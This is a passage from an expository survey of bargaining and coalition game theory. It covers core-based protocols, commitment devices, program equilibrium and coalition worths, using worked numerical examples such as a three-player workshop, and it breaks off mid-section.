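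Okada reads the exclusions as involuntary unemployment, because a worker as able as the other ends up without a job after an unlucky draw. He contrasts this with a model by Lars Stole and Jeffrey Zwiebel, in which the workers already have jobs and renegotiate their wages one at a time. That model leads to the Shapley value, so the owner gets 38 instead of 48. On this reading, a worker's share is 11 as an employee, whom the owner must bargain with, and 6 as an applicant, whom the owner can pass over. This distinction seems a more useful guide to choosing between the two divisions than either set of axioms.

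### The core point with the largest product

The limit, (48, 6, 6), is the corner of the core that is worst for the owner. *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010) explains why the protocol ends up there. Its solution is the core division with the largest product of payoffs. In the workshop, an equal split has the largest product of all divisions but is outside the core. Within the core, moving a unit from the owner to a worker always raises the product, so it is largest when both workers get their maximum of 6. The product is then 1,728, compared with 486 at the nucleolus.

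Compte and Jehiel study a protocol in which only one team may form and each proposer is drawn at random. They prove that if its stationary equilibria become efficient as the players become patient, the payoffs approach this solution. Equal chances to propose move the payoffs towards an equal split, as they do when only the whole group can produce anything. Because coalitions can leave, the payoffs become only as equal as the core allows. Serrano's 2020 survey lists a later version by Ricardo Nieva in which the players submit simultaneous demands.

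A non-empty core doesn't guarantee that such efficient equilibria exist. Okada (2012), in *The Stationary Equilibrium of Three-Person Cooperative Games*, proves that they do approach efficiency when some "central" player belongs to every coalition that forms. The owner is one in the workshop. The owner's payoff equation can be written as

(1 − δ)V1 = (1/3) × [v(S) − δ × (what the members of S expect in total)],

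where S is the coalition the owner would propose. The left-hand side is at most 0.6 at δ = 0.99, because V1 can't exceed 60, so the bracket is at most 1.8. Since the owner picks the best coalition available, the same bracket for all three players can't be larger. That means the three together expect at least 58.8. As δ approaches 1, the possible loss shrinks to nothing.

Which core division results still depends on each player's chance of proposing. If the owner proposes 90% of the time and each worker 5%, patient players always form the full group and the payoffs are (54, 3, 3). Okada showed in general that patient players always form the full group exactly when sharing v(N) in proportion to these chances gives a core division. The protocol can therefore produce any core division if the chances are set in proportion to its payoffs, as an earlier paper by H. Yan showed. The modeller then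 has to justify those chances, as with the proposal weights in alternating offers.

### When the full group doesn't form

With equal chances to propose, sharing in proportion means equal shares, and these are in the core if

v(N)/n ≥ v(S)/s for every coalition S,

where n and s are the numbers of players in N and S. In the workshop this fails, since the average is 20 for the full group and 27 for the owner and one worker. If a pair could make only 40, it would hold, and each player would get 20. The owner would then gain nothing from being the one person the workshop can't do without.

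Kalyan Chatterjee, Bhaskar Dutta, Debraj Ray and Kunal Sengupta found the same condition in 1993 for a different protocol, where a fixed order decides who proposes first and the first player to refuse makes the next proposal. Okada derived it in 1996 for a protocol where proposers are chosen at random. In both protocols, the condition is necessary and sufficient for patient players to form the full group in a stationary equilibrium, whoever proposes first. Okada concludes that the result is robust to changes in who gets to propose.

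When the condition fails, though, the rule for choosing the next proposer matters a lot. In the workshop under the 1993 rules, let w be what a player gets as the proposer. A player who refuses proposes next, so a proposer must offer a partner δw. If the owner and one worker form a pair, w = 54 − δw, so w = 54/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.99 the proposer gets 27.1, the partner gets 26.9 and the other worker gets nothing. Including the second worker would add only 6 to the total, but the proposer would have to give that worker almost 27, so nobody does it. The players lose 6 however patient they are, even though the core isn't empty.

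Patience doesn't help here because a worker who refuses is certain to make the next offer, so the owner can't turn to the other worker. Kawamori (2006), in *Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining with Generalized Selection of Proposers*, sets up a family of protocols in which the chances of proposing depend on who refused last, with the 1993 and 1996 rules at the two extremes. If a player who refuses in the workshop proposes next with probability r, and each of the others with probability (1 − r)/2, the same equations give (48, 6, 6) in the limit for every r below 1. The 27–27 split survives only when the refuser is certain to propose. But at r = 0.9, δ has to reach about 0.99 before the full group forms, so the two extremes may still be the better guide for bargainers of ordinary patience.

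All this assumes that an agreement is final. If the owner and player 2 have signed a contract worth 54 without player 3, a new contract that includes player 3 would add 6. In a version that Okada published in 2000, the first agreement stays in force while the players try to replace it with a larger one, and each signatory must accept the change. Players collect their payoffs round by round. In every stationary equilibrium, they reach an efficient coalition within n − 1 rounds, or two rounds for the workshop. Player 3 can't get more than the extra 6, since nobody who has already signed will accept less than they already have.

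However, inefficiency can persist even when everybody is fully informed and free to renegotiate. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, survey models where this happens because a coalition's formation affects outsiders' payoffs, as a cartel affects its competitors.

### When the core is empty

In the three-player voting game, any two players can win the whole prize of 1, so a division is in the core only if each pair gets at least 1. The three pairs' shares would then add up to at least 3. That sum counts each player twice, so the players would need at least 1.5 in total, but the prize is only 1. The core is therefore empty, because whatever the division, some pair can do better on its own.

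A bargaining protocol still produces an answer when the core is empty. In 1989 David Baron and John Ferejohn used the random-proposer game to model a legislature. A pair always forms and takes the whole prize, so by symmetry each player expects 1/3 before the proposer is drawn. The proposer offers one partner δ/3, keeps 1 − δ/3, and gives the third player nothing. With patient players the shares are about 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The average share of 1/3 each is also the Shapley value, but no single play divides the prize equally.

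The voting game wastes nothing, because two players already make as much as three. An empty core can lead to waste if the workshop is changed so that any two of the three can make 54 and all three can still make 60. No player can then get more than 6 in the core, which leaves most of the 60 unclaimed, so the core is empty. In the random-proposer game, a pair always forms when δ is above 1/3, because each player expects 18, so a third partner would cost 18δ and add only 6. Patient players end up with about 36, 18 and 0, and the loss of 6 doesn't shrink as δ approaches 1. The original workshop avoids this loss because the owner belongs to every coalition, while no player does here. Okada's classification of three-player games shows that, in general, inefficiency with random proposers persists in the limit when the core is empty.

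### Axioms for bargaining under threat

Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, use axioms to derive the solution that Compte and Jehiel get from a protocol, which fills in the other half of Nash's plan. They describe a game by the payoffs the whole group can reach, a disagreement payoff for each player, and, for each smaller coalition, a set of payoffs it could threaten to take by leaving. A threat *blocks* a division if it would give every member of the coalition more than the division does.

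Their solution may contain several divisions, and it has to satisfy six axioms. Four are Nash's conditions, adjusted for threats. Efficiency compares only unblocked divisions, scale invariance rescales the threats along with the payoffs, symmetry applies only where no smaller coalition has any power, and independence of irrelevant alternatives keeps the threats fixed when some divisions become unavailable. The other two are:

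- Continuity: if a sequence of games converges to some game, the limit of their solutions is a solution of that game.
- Expansion: suppose only two divisions are possible, no threat blocks either, and the solution includes the first. Then one can multiply each player's payoffs by some factor above 1, the same in both divisions, so that the solution still includes the first although the threats haven't grown.

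Only one solution satisfies all six. It picks the unblocked division that maximises the product of the players' gains over their disagreement payoffs. If each coalition can threaten any division of its worth, the unblocked divisions are the core, and the solution for the workshop is again (48, 6, 6).

The new axiom, expansion, follows from scale invariance when there are no coalitions, but with coalitions it rules out formulas that subtract something for a coalition's threats before multiplying. Ray and Vohra give an example in which players 1 and 2 can leave and share 2, and the whole group must choose between (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4). Suppose a rule subtracts 1 from the payoffs of players 1 and 2, their average payoff from leaving. The products are then 2 × 2 × 1 and 1 × 1 × 4, a tie. If all payoffs in the two divisions rise by 10%, the products become about 5.8 and 6.3, and the rule no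 longer selects the first division. Any other expansion breaks the tie the same way, so the rule violates the axiom.

The proof reverses this argument. By scale invariance, enlarging the payoffs while the threats stay fixed is equivalent to shrinking the threats while the payoffs stay fixed. Shrinking the threats until they disappear leaves ordinary bargaining, where the solution maximizes the Nash product. A threat can therefore rule out a division, but it can't affect the choice among the divisions that are left. If the owner and one worker could make 36 instead of 54, the solution would be 20 each, as if they could make nothing. The Shapley value would give the owner 32.

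This extends the outside option principle from one player to a group. Ray and Vohra let the modeller choose whether what a single player gets alone counts as a disagreement payoff, a threat, or both, but the axioms leave no such choice for larger coalitions. The whole argument depends on the Expansion axiom, even though it matters only when two divisions tie. It is the first axiom to reject for anyone who thinks a good fallback should raise a group's share even when the group has no reason to use it.

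Ray and Vohra also question the threats that the core allows. The core holds the full group to a particular division but lets the owner and player 2 threaten any split of 54, even though they too would have to bargain if they left. So Ray and Vohra allow each coalition to threaten only solutions to its own bargaining problem, worked out from smaller coalitions to larger ones. With transferable utility, this means a coalition can threaten only to split its worth equally.

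In the workshop, the pair can then threaten only (27, 27), which blocks a division if the owner and that worker both get less than 27. Paying the owner 27 is enough to stop both pairs from leaving. The workers split the remaining 33 equally, so the solution is (27, 16.5, 16.5). Paying each worker 27 instead would leave the owner only 6 and give a smaller product of payoffs. In the voting game, which has no core, the same method gives two players 1/2 each and the third 0. Such a solution exists for every game with transferable utility in which separate coalitions never lose by merging.

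The owner's payoff drops from 48 to 27 because the method considers threats only from inside each coalition. When bargaining with player 2, the owner could use player 3's presence to push for more than 27. Ray and Vohra leave such outside threats to later work because, with them, the calculation has no smallest coalition to start from. Ray and Vohra derive this solution from the axioms and the consistency requirement, and it differs greatly from what either protocol above gives the owner and two workers together.

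*Bargaining sets*, which Aumann and Maschler introduced in 1964, use a different test of whether a threat is credible. A coalition's objection doesn't count if others can answer it with a counter-objection. In Serrano and Vohra's protocols for bargaining sets, the proposer must confirm a coalition's agreement after the other members have accepted.

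## Conditional commitments in place of binding agreements

In most of the protocols so far, players exchange offers, and an accepted offer binds them. In another group of reductions, there are no offers, and each player chooses in advance how to respond to the others. Cooperation holds because a player who departs from it triggers a response that leaves that player worse off. The oldest version relies on repeating the game.

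### Endless repetition and the β-core

Suppose two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect if they play only once.

If the same two people play this game endlessly and care about their average payoff, each can cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. The 5 earned in one round doesn't change an average over infinitely many rounds, so defecting lowers a player's average from 3 to 1.

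Robert Aumann's 1959 theorem extends this reasoning to coalitions. A set of strategies is a *strong equilibrium* if no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their strategies while everyone else's stay the same. A coalition is *β-effective* for certain payoffs if it can answer every joint strategy of the outsiders with one that gives each member at least those payoffs. The *β-core* is the set of feasible payoffs for which no coalition is β-effective for payoffs that all its members prefer. Aumann proved that the strong equilibria of the endlessly repeated game give exactly the β-core of the game played once. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann 1960) states the theorem in terms of "acceptable" points, and *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann 1961) shows that the payoffs of these points are the β-core.

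The β version differs from the more obvious α version, which requires a coalition to find one joint strategy that works whatever the outsiders do. In Aumann's example, players 1 and 2 jointly choose A or B while player 3 chooses left or right. The pair gets (1, −1) from A and left, (−1, 1) from B and right, and (0, 0) otherwise. No single plan guarantees both of them 0, because player 2 may lose if they choose A and player 1 may lose if they choose B. Under the β version, they can respond to player 3's strategy. If player 3 goes left 70% of the time, for example, they can choose A 30% of the time and average 0 each. The β version is the right one for the repeated game because deviators from an equilibrium take the others' strategies as given, including any retaliation.

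In the prisoner's dilemma, the β-core contains (3, 3) but also (4.33, 1), which the players reach if player 2 always cooperates and player 1 defects two thirds of the time. In other games, such as the voting game, the β-core is empty.

Aumann's result also doesn't fully reduce cooperation to individual choices, because a strong equilibrium must still withstand coalitions that plan together. The retaliation may hurt the players who carry it out, too. *Refinements of the β-core and the strong equilibrium and the Aumann proposition* (1988) requires the remaining players to respond to a deviating coalition in their own best interest, and adjusts the β-core in the same way. The payoffs from strong equilibria then lie in the adjusted β-core, but the proof no longer shows that every payoff in the adjusted β-core comes from a strong equilibrium.

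### Commitments that respond to commitments

In a game played only once, nobody can retaliate in a later round, but a player can commit to a response beforehand, for example by giving an agent irrevocable instructions. Two such commitments may contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, since each would have to be $50 below the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players commit to copying the other's action, they could both cooperate or both defect. If one commits to copying and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome satisfies both commitments.

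Nigel Howard's theory of metagames (1971) avoided the circle with an infinite hierarchy, in which each level of commitments responds only to the level below. Kalai and colleagues found a simpler solution, in which each commitment responds to the other player's commitment and never to the action that results from it. If each shop's advertisement responds only to its competitor's *posted* price, both posted prices are $500 and both shops sell at $450.

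Each player i has a set D_i of commitment *devices*, and a function R assigns a pair of actions to every pair of devices. The players choose devices simultaneously and get the payoffs of the actions that R assigns. Since R is defined for every pair of devices, the outcome is always well defined.

Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, keep commitments that respond to actions and use a rule to deal with contradictions. If the commitments don't lead to one outcome that all players accept as the best of those consistent with them, everyone gets 0, which is no more than any outcome of the original game would give them. With two players, this supports any outcome that gives each at least what they can guarantee alone. With four or more, it supports every outcome, because the commitments can be chosen so that any player who deviates alone causes a contradiction and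 gets 0. Only the rule then deters deviation, and it is hard to see who would impose it.

### Hiring a lawyer

Kalai and colleagues illustrate their model with a divorce that has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can be cooperative (C) or aggressive (A), either in person or through a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else, which is possible because the lawyers know each other's type. In each cell of the table, player 1's action comes first.

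| | Player 2: flexible lawyer | Player 2: tough lawyer | Player 2: alone, C | Player 2: alone, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: flexible lawyer** | C, C | A, A | A, C | A, A |
| **Player 1: tough lawyer** | A, A | A, A | A, C | A, A |
| **Player 1: alone, C** | C, A | C, A | C, C | C, A |
| **Player 1: alone, A** | A, A | A, A | A, C | A, A |

With the payoffs above, if both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each gets 3. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer gets only 1, because the other side's flexible lawyer becomes aggressive. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other spouse does. Both spouses hiring tough lawyers is also an equilibrium, because each gets 1 and neither can do better by changing lawyers.

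The lawyers must also be able to recognise each other. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro argued in 1985 that delegating to an agent whom the other side can't observe doesn't really change the equilibrium of a game. Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai replied in 1993 that it can, if we consider only perfect equilibria.

### A lottery that neither player controls

Cooperation is harder to arrange when the best outcomes favour one player. Kalai and colleagues use a game called fight-or-relinquish:

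| | Player 2: fight | Player 2: relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1: relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player gets more by fighting, whatever the other does, so without commitments both fight and get 2. No pair of definite actions gives both players more than 2. They can average 5 each only if each is equally likely to be the one who relinquishes. In a repeated game they could take turns, but a single play requires a lottery that neither player can rig.

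Each player's device therefore has three parts: a proposed lottery over the outcomes, a number r between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both players propose the same lottery, the fractional part of r1 + r2 determines the result. Suppose player 2 relinquishes if this fraction is below 0.5, and player 1 relinquishes otherwise. With r1 = 0.7 and r2 = 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the fraction is 0.3, so player 2 relinquishes. If player 2 chooses r2 uniformly at random, all fractions are equally likely whatever r1 is, so player 1 can't improve their odds by choosing a particular r1. The same is true for player 2 if player 1 chooses r1 this way.

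If the players propose different lotteries, the devices play the fallback actions the players named, and in equilibrium both name fighting. A player who proposes anything other than the equilibrium lottery therefore faces a fight and gets at most 2, compared with 5 from the lottery. The devices must still bind the players after the draw, since the loser would rather fight for 2 than relinquish and get 0.

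The parties can run the lottery without a mediator. Kalai and colleagues describe a contract in which each party seals the number 1 or 2 in an envelope, and the outcome depends on whether the numbers match. If one party chooses at random, the other's choice doesn't affect the odds.

The construction works for every finite two-player game. A payoff pair is *feasible* if some lottery over the outcomes produces it. It is *individually rational* if each player gets at least their minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the other player can hold them to. The commitment folk theorem states that one set of devices can make every feasible, individually rational payoff pair an equilibrium payoff. "Folk theorem" is the usual name for the matching result about repeated games. In fight-or-relinquish, these payoffs fill the triangle with corners (2, 2), (2, 8) and (8, 2). Covering the whole triangle takes infinitely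 many devices, but a finite set covers every lottery whose probabilities are whole percentages.

In some games, a punishment works only if it is unpredictable. Kalai and colleagues change the example so that a fight also involves choosing style A or style B. Player 2, the copier, gets 3 if the styles match and 1 if they don't, and player 1, the trend setter, gets the reverse. To hold the copier to an average of 2, the trend setter must pick a style at random. But each device plays a definite action, and a copier who could read the fallback would match it and get 3. So the trend setter picks the fallback at random before submitting the device, and the rules don't allow any device to respond to that choice.

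### The right not to commit

Unlike Nash in the model with threats, Kalai and colleagues require the devices to be *voluntary*, so that a player can still play the original game. For each action, the player must have a neutral device that takes this action whatever the other player chooses, and each of the other player's devices must respond in the same way to all of these neutral devices. In the lawyers table, for example, player 2's action is the same in the last two rows of each column.

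The second part protects players who decline to commit. If the copier's device could respond to the style an uncommitted trend setter had chosen, it would always match that style, and the trend setter would get 1 instead of 2. Because it can't, a player can always get at least their minmax payoff by refusing to commit, so no equilibrium gives them less.

In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version of the paper, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues contrast voluntary commitments with the design of new games by an outside authority, which they trace to Nash's 1953 paper. The authority replaces the original game and requires everybody to play the new one, an approach they call "brute force". With voluntary commitments, players can ignore the commitment devices, but somebody must still make sure that a device works as intended once it is chosen.

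With three or more players, the same technique yields every feasible payoff that gives each player at least what the others can hold them to by acting together. The punishers also use a lottery to coordinate their punishment, which can make it harsher. Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose left or right, and player 3 wins 1 by correctly guessing whether both go left, both go right, or they differ. If players 1 and 2 randomise separately, they do best by each going left with probability 2/3, and player 3 wins with probability 4/9. With a joint lottery, they can make the three cases equally likely, which reduces player 3's probability of winning to 1/3.

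This version of the theorem stops only individuals from deviating. In the workshop it would allow any division of the 60, including 20 each, which the owner and one worker could improve on by leaving together. Aumann's strong equilibrium rules such divisions out. Kalai and colleagues mention that Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz independently studied a similar extension of a game in 2006 and focused on strong equilibria.

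### Programs that read each other

In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), players make commitments by submitting computer programs that can read each other's text. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so the two copies are an equilibrium in which both players get 3. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard.

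For n players, Tennenholtz's program compares the text of the other players' programs with its own, one by one. If one differs, it plays its part of the strategy that holds that player to their minmax payoff. If all match, it plays its part of the agreed outcome. Tennenholtz proves that every individually rational payoff the players can reach by randomising independently is an equilibrium payoff.

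Separate randomising limits what players can achieve in fight-or-relinquish. The best equal payoff it allows is 3⅛ each, when each program relinquishes with probability 3/8. Both players then fight 39% of the time and both relinquish 14% of the time. Kalai and colleagues report the same payoff for the version with styles, and note that Tennenholtz considered only players who each submit one definite program. Aumann's *correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, does even worse here because players can ignore a recommendation and fighting is always better.

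| What the players can use | Best equal payoff in fight-or-relinquish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| A mediator's recommendations | 2 |
| Programs that randomise separately | 3.125 |
| Devices with a joint lottery | 5 |
| Endless repetition, taking turns | 5 |

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". Two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one contains an extra space. The devices in the commitment folk theorem have a similar weakness, because the players must propose exactly the same lottery. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a real estate office with endless contracts on the shelf, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one, which they would be unlikely to do without talking first.

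Caspar Oesterheld's solution is a program that simulates its opponent. It cooperates with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise does what the other program would do against it. When it meets a copy of itself, each simulation starts another until one cooperates unconditionally, and then every program that started a simulation cooperates too. Against a program that always defects, it defects 99% of the time, so the defector averages 1.04, far less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. The two programs don't need to have the same text for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

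### Promises to pay

Players can also try to get cooperation through binding promises of money. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000), Jackson and Wilkie let players promise each other payments before the game that depend on the actions they take in it. The result isn't always efficient, even though everybody knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how this can happen. Suppose player 1 promises player 2 a payment of 1.01 if player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. Player 1 still prefers to defect, but player 2 now gets 1.01 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Player 2 therefore cooperates, and player 1 ends up with 3.99. Player 2's own promises can't prevent this, because player 1 can also promise to return whatever player 2 pays.

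If both players make definite promises, each can secure almost 4 given what the other has promised. Together they can make at most 6, so they can't both get that much. No equilibrium in definite promises therefore leads to mutual cooperation.

With the flexible lawyers, the same payoffs lead to (3, 3), because a player who changes lawyers also changes how the other side's lawyer behaves. Changing a promise of payment leaves the other player's promise as it was. So cooperation in this example requires commitments that respond to the other player's commitments, not just the ability to bind oneself.

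### When players have private information

Commitments can also transmit information. In an example by Kalai and colleagues, a treasure lies in one of three places with equal probability. Players 1 and 2 live in the first two places, and each knows whether the treasure is at their own place. They can't communicate, and both must go to the right place to dig it up. Without commitment devices, they succeed at most two thirds of the time.

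Each player now has two devices to choose from. A stubborn device goes to the player's own home. A flexible device goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if both are flexible. If each player chooses the stubborn device exactly when the treasure is at their own home, the players always find it.

The players in the treasure hunt want the same thing, but players whose interests conflict may want to lie. Françoise Forges's *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the folk theorem to this case. The equilibrium payoffs are those that are feasible, individually rational for each player given what that player knows, and *incentive compatible*, which means that no player gains by pretending to have different information. Forges's *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games* (2016) studies players who talk directly and then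 sign a contract that either can still reject after learning from the conversation.

The link between repetition and commitment is also weaker when players have private information. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* covers a class of such games that includes contributions to public goods. In this class, every equilibrium payoff of the repeated game is also available through commitment in a single play, but some payoffs available through commitment are not equilibrium payoffs of the repeated game.

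DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, add devices that reveal verifiable information to some devices and not to others. In their main example, country 1 offers to split a territory, and country 2 goes to war if it rejects the offer. Suppose war costs each side 0.1 of the territory's value, and country 2 wins with probability 0.6 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A strong country 2 then expects 0.5 from war and a weak one expects 0.2. If country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong, its best offer is 0.2, which a strong country 2 rejects and goes to war.

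Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also find a weak point in its defences, which country 1 would attack, so country 2 keeps them out. A conditional device lets country 2 admit inspectors on the condition that country 1's device commits to leave the weak point alone and to offer 0.6 to a strong country 2 and 0.3 to a weak one. A strong country 2 then gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, and country 1 gets 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it expects from fighting a strong opponent.

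Forges's theorem doesn't cover this settlement, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong if its claim went unchecked. Inspection makes the lie impossible, so DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop incentive compatibility. The equilibrium payoffs in their model include every efficient, individually rational outcome. They present the result as an upper limit on the cooperation that advanced AI agents, or people with better technology for commitment and transparency, could achieve.

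Country 1 may not like this settlement. Before learning country 2's strength, it expects 0.64 from the settlement, but 0.70 from offering 0.2 and risking war. The settlement is an equilibrium only because country 2 can use its device to threaten to reject every offer, which would leave country 1 with 0.54. Other settlements are also possible. If country 1 offered each type exactly what that type expects from war, there would also be no war, and country 1 would expect 0.74.

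### Choosing among the agreements

The theorems show that self-interested players can cooperate even in a single play, but they don't determine how the players divide the gains. When two players divide a pie, every split is an equilibrium under the commitment folk theorem, as in the plain demand game, so commitment devices don't solve the problem Nash set out to solve. Kalai and colleagues also don't settle which devices exist in real life or who would build them, though they think contracts combined with conversation are a natural candidate.

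Others have looked for commitment procedures that produce only good outcomes. Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz found in 2017 that a certain class of sequential procedures can always produce efficiency with two players but not with four or more. In *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) proposes a procedure that works for any number of players. In each round, the players take turns announcing which strategy they will commit to, then vote on whether to accept the commitments. If everyone accepts, the commitments become binding. Otherwise there is another round, and if the last round also fails, they play the original game without commitments.

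Suppose the original game is the prisoner's dilemma, with player 1 moving first. Without commitments, both defect. With one round of announcements, player 1 can announce cooperation. Player 2 would prefer to announce defection, but player 1 would vote against that and both would get a payoff of 1. So player 2 also announces cooperation, and both vote yes.

More generally, a player who votes no gets the equilibrium payoff of the procedure with one round fewer, so adding a round never hurts anyone. Xiong shows that if the outcome is still inefficient, an extra round makes everybody better off. Since the game has only finitely many outcomes, the outcome is efficient once there are enough rounds. This result holds for every subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided that no player is indifferent between two outcomes unless everybody is.

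The procedure does little to decide who gains, though. Suppose two people choose between a boxing match and a concert. If they go together, the one who prefers that event gets 3 and the other gets 1. If they go separately, both get 0. If the boxing fan moves first in the original game, they both go to the boxing match, and the boxing fan would veto any other plan. If the concert fan moves first, they both go to the concert. Both outcomes are efficient, so the procedure leaves them unchanged.

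Kalai and colleagues suggest restricting the commitment devices instead, so that only efficient or "fair" payoffs remain. They list Nash's 1953 model as an early example.

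## Where coalition worths come from

The commitment models start from a game with actions and payoffs. The protocols for the Shapley value, the nucleolus and the core instead take the worths v(S) as given, such as the 54 that the owner and one worker can make. This is harmless for a workshop if a worker who is left out can't affect what the others make. But in a market, a firm's profit depends on how much its rivals sell, so computing v(S) from the strategic game requires an assumption about how the outsiders would behave.

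### Assuming the worst of outsiders

Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined v(S), the worth of a coalition S, as the largest total payoff its members can guarantee when everyone else acts together to keep that total low, a definition that Kohlberg and Neyman restate. This makes sense in a zero-sum game, but in other games the outsiders may have to lower their own payoffs to lower that of S.

Kohlberg and Neyman's examples about a public official show that this definition leaves out whether a group can punish outsiders without hurting itself. Suppose two applicants each have a project worth 1, and neither can start without the official's approval. In one version, the official decides on each project separately, and in the other, the official must approve both or neither. In both versions, a group that includes the official is worth the number of applicants in it, and any other group is worth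 0. The characteristic function is therefore the same, and the Shapley value gives the official 1 and each applicant 0.5. But the official is in a weaker position in the second version, because an official who sides with one applicant can't punish the other without also punishing their partner.

This weakness doesn't show up in the worths because the calculation assumes that the official approves everything when finding what the official's side can earn, and rejects everything when finding what the other side can earn. Shapley objected in 1953 that the characteristic function doesn't distinguish a threat that hurts both sides from one that hurts only its target.

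John Harsanyi's 1963 remedy extends Nash's game of threats to coalitions. Each coalition plays one zero-sum game against everyone else over the difference between their total payoffs, and the value of that game is the coalition's *threat power*. To find a player's payoff, one averages the threat power of the coalitions of each size that include the player, and then averages the results over all sizes. If the official decides case by case, the official has threat power 0 alone, 1 with one applicant and 2 with both, and so gets 1, as before. With a blanket decision, the numbers are 0, 0 and 2, and the official gets 2/3, the same as each applicant. With many applicants, the official gets half of the total when deciding case by case and about a quarter with a blanket decision.

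Kohlberg and Neyman derive this value from axioms similar to Shapley's and one new axiom, which requires every player to get 0 if no coalition, including the full group, has any threat power.

### Three firms in one market

Suppose three firms with no costs simultaneously choose how much of the same good to sell, at a price of 1 − Q, where Q is the total quantity. A seller whose rivals sell R in total picks q to maximise (1 − R − q)q, which gives q = (1 − R)/2, so each seller's quantity equals the price. With m independent sellers, the price is therefore 1/(m + 1) and each earns 1/(m + 1)². A cartel counts as one seller. Three separate firms earn 1/16 each, a cartel of two and its rival earn 1/9 each, and a cartel of all three earns 1/4, or 1/12 per firm.

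In *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts*, Chan (2024) compares several conventions for setting the worth of a lone firm in markets like this one.

| What a group that leaves expects of the others | Worth of one firm | Worth of two firms | Divisions of 1/4 that no group would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| They flood the market until the price is 0 | 0 | 0 | All of them |
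| They compete separately | 1/16 | 1/9 | Those that give each firm at least 1/16 |
| They stay together as a cartel | 1/9 | 1/9 | None |

Under the first convention, even (1/4, 0, 0) is stable, although a firm with nothing could earn 1/16 by leaving if the others then competed separately. The second convention defines the *γ-core*, the divisions that give every coalition at least what it would earn if all the outsiders acted separately. The equal split is in the γ-core. The third convention defines the *δ-core* (unrelated to the discount factor δ), which is empty here because each of the three firms would need at least 1/9, for a total of 1/3, and only 1/4 is available.

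In this market the second convention is the most believable. After one firm leaves, the other two would earn 1/18 each by keeping their cartel, nothing by flooding the market, and 1/16 each by competing with each other, so they would rather split up. The firm that left then gets 1/16, less than the 1/12 it gave up.

Chan proves that the γ-core is non-empty in such markets for any number of firms, even if their costs differ, as long as every seller would produce something in every arrangement. The δ-core is empty when there are many firms, or when three or more have similar costs, but large cost differences can make it non-empty. For example, if firm 1 has no costs and the other two pay c per unit, the δ-core is non-empty once c reaches 1/6, because a high-cost firm earns little alone.

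The flooding convention ignores costs. At c = 0.3 it still makes every smaller group worth 0, so the Shapley value gives each firm 0.083. Flooding the market costs an inefficient firm more, and Harsanyi's value accounts for this, giving 0.168 to firm 1 and 0.041 to each of the others.

Coalition worths also depend on the type of competition. If three equally efficient firms set prices instead of quantities, they undercut each other until profits disappear, so a group that leaves earns 0 however the others organise. These are the same worths as when the others flood the market, but nobody has to carry out a threat.

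### Letting worths depend on outsiders

A *partition function*, which Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced in 1963, gives a coalition's worth for every way the outsiders might organise, so no convention is needed. A lone firm is then worth 1/16 when the others compete and 1/9 when they merge. This is a positive *externality*, meaning that outsiders gain when others merge. The economist Eric Maskin suggests in *How can cooperative game theory be made more relevant to economics* that economists prefer non-cooperative theory partly because characteristic functions exclude externalities, which are central to competition between companies and trade between nations.

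The γ convention is less convincing in an example that Maskin used in 2003 and that is discussed in *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities* (de Clippel and Serrano, 2008). Three people can produce a public good. All three together make 24, players 1 and 2 make 12, players 1 and 3 make 13, and players 2 and 3 make 14. Anyone who stays out while the other two cooperate gets 9, and if nobody cooperates, everyone gets 0. If one player leaves, the other two would stay together because they get nothing apart. Each player can therefore count on 9 by leaving, and 24 is not enough to give all three players 9.

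In Maskin's protocol, the players bargain in a fixed order. Player 1 offers player 2 a payment for the right to represent them. If player 2 accepts, player 1 makes an offer to player 3. If player 2 refuses, the two bid against each other for player 3, who can accept either bid or neither. Maskin selects the equilibrium in which the higher bidder wins and pays what winning would have been worth to the loser.

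One can solve the example backwards:

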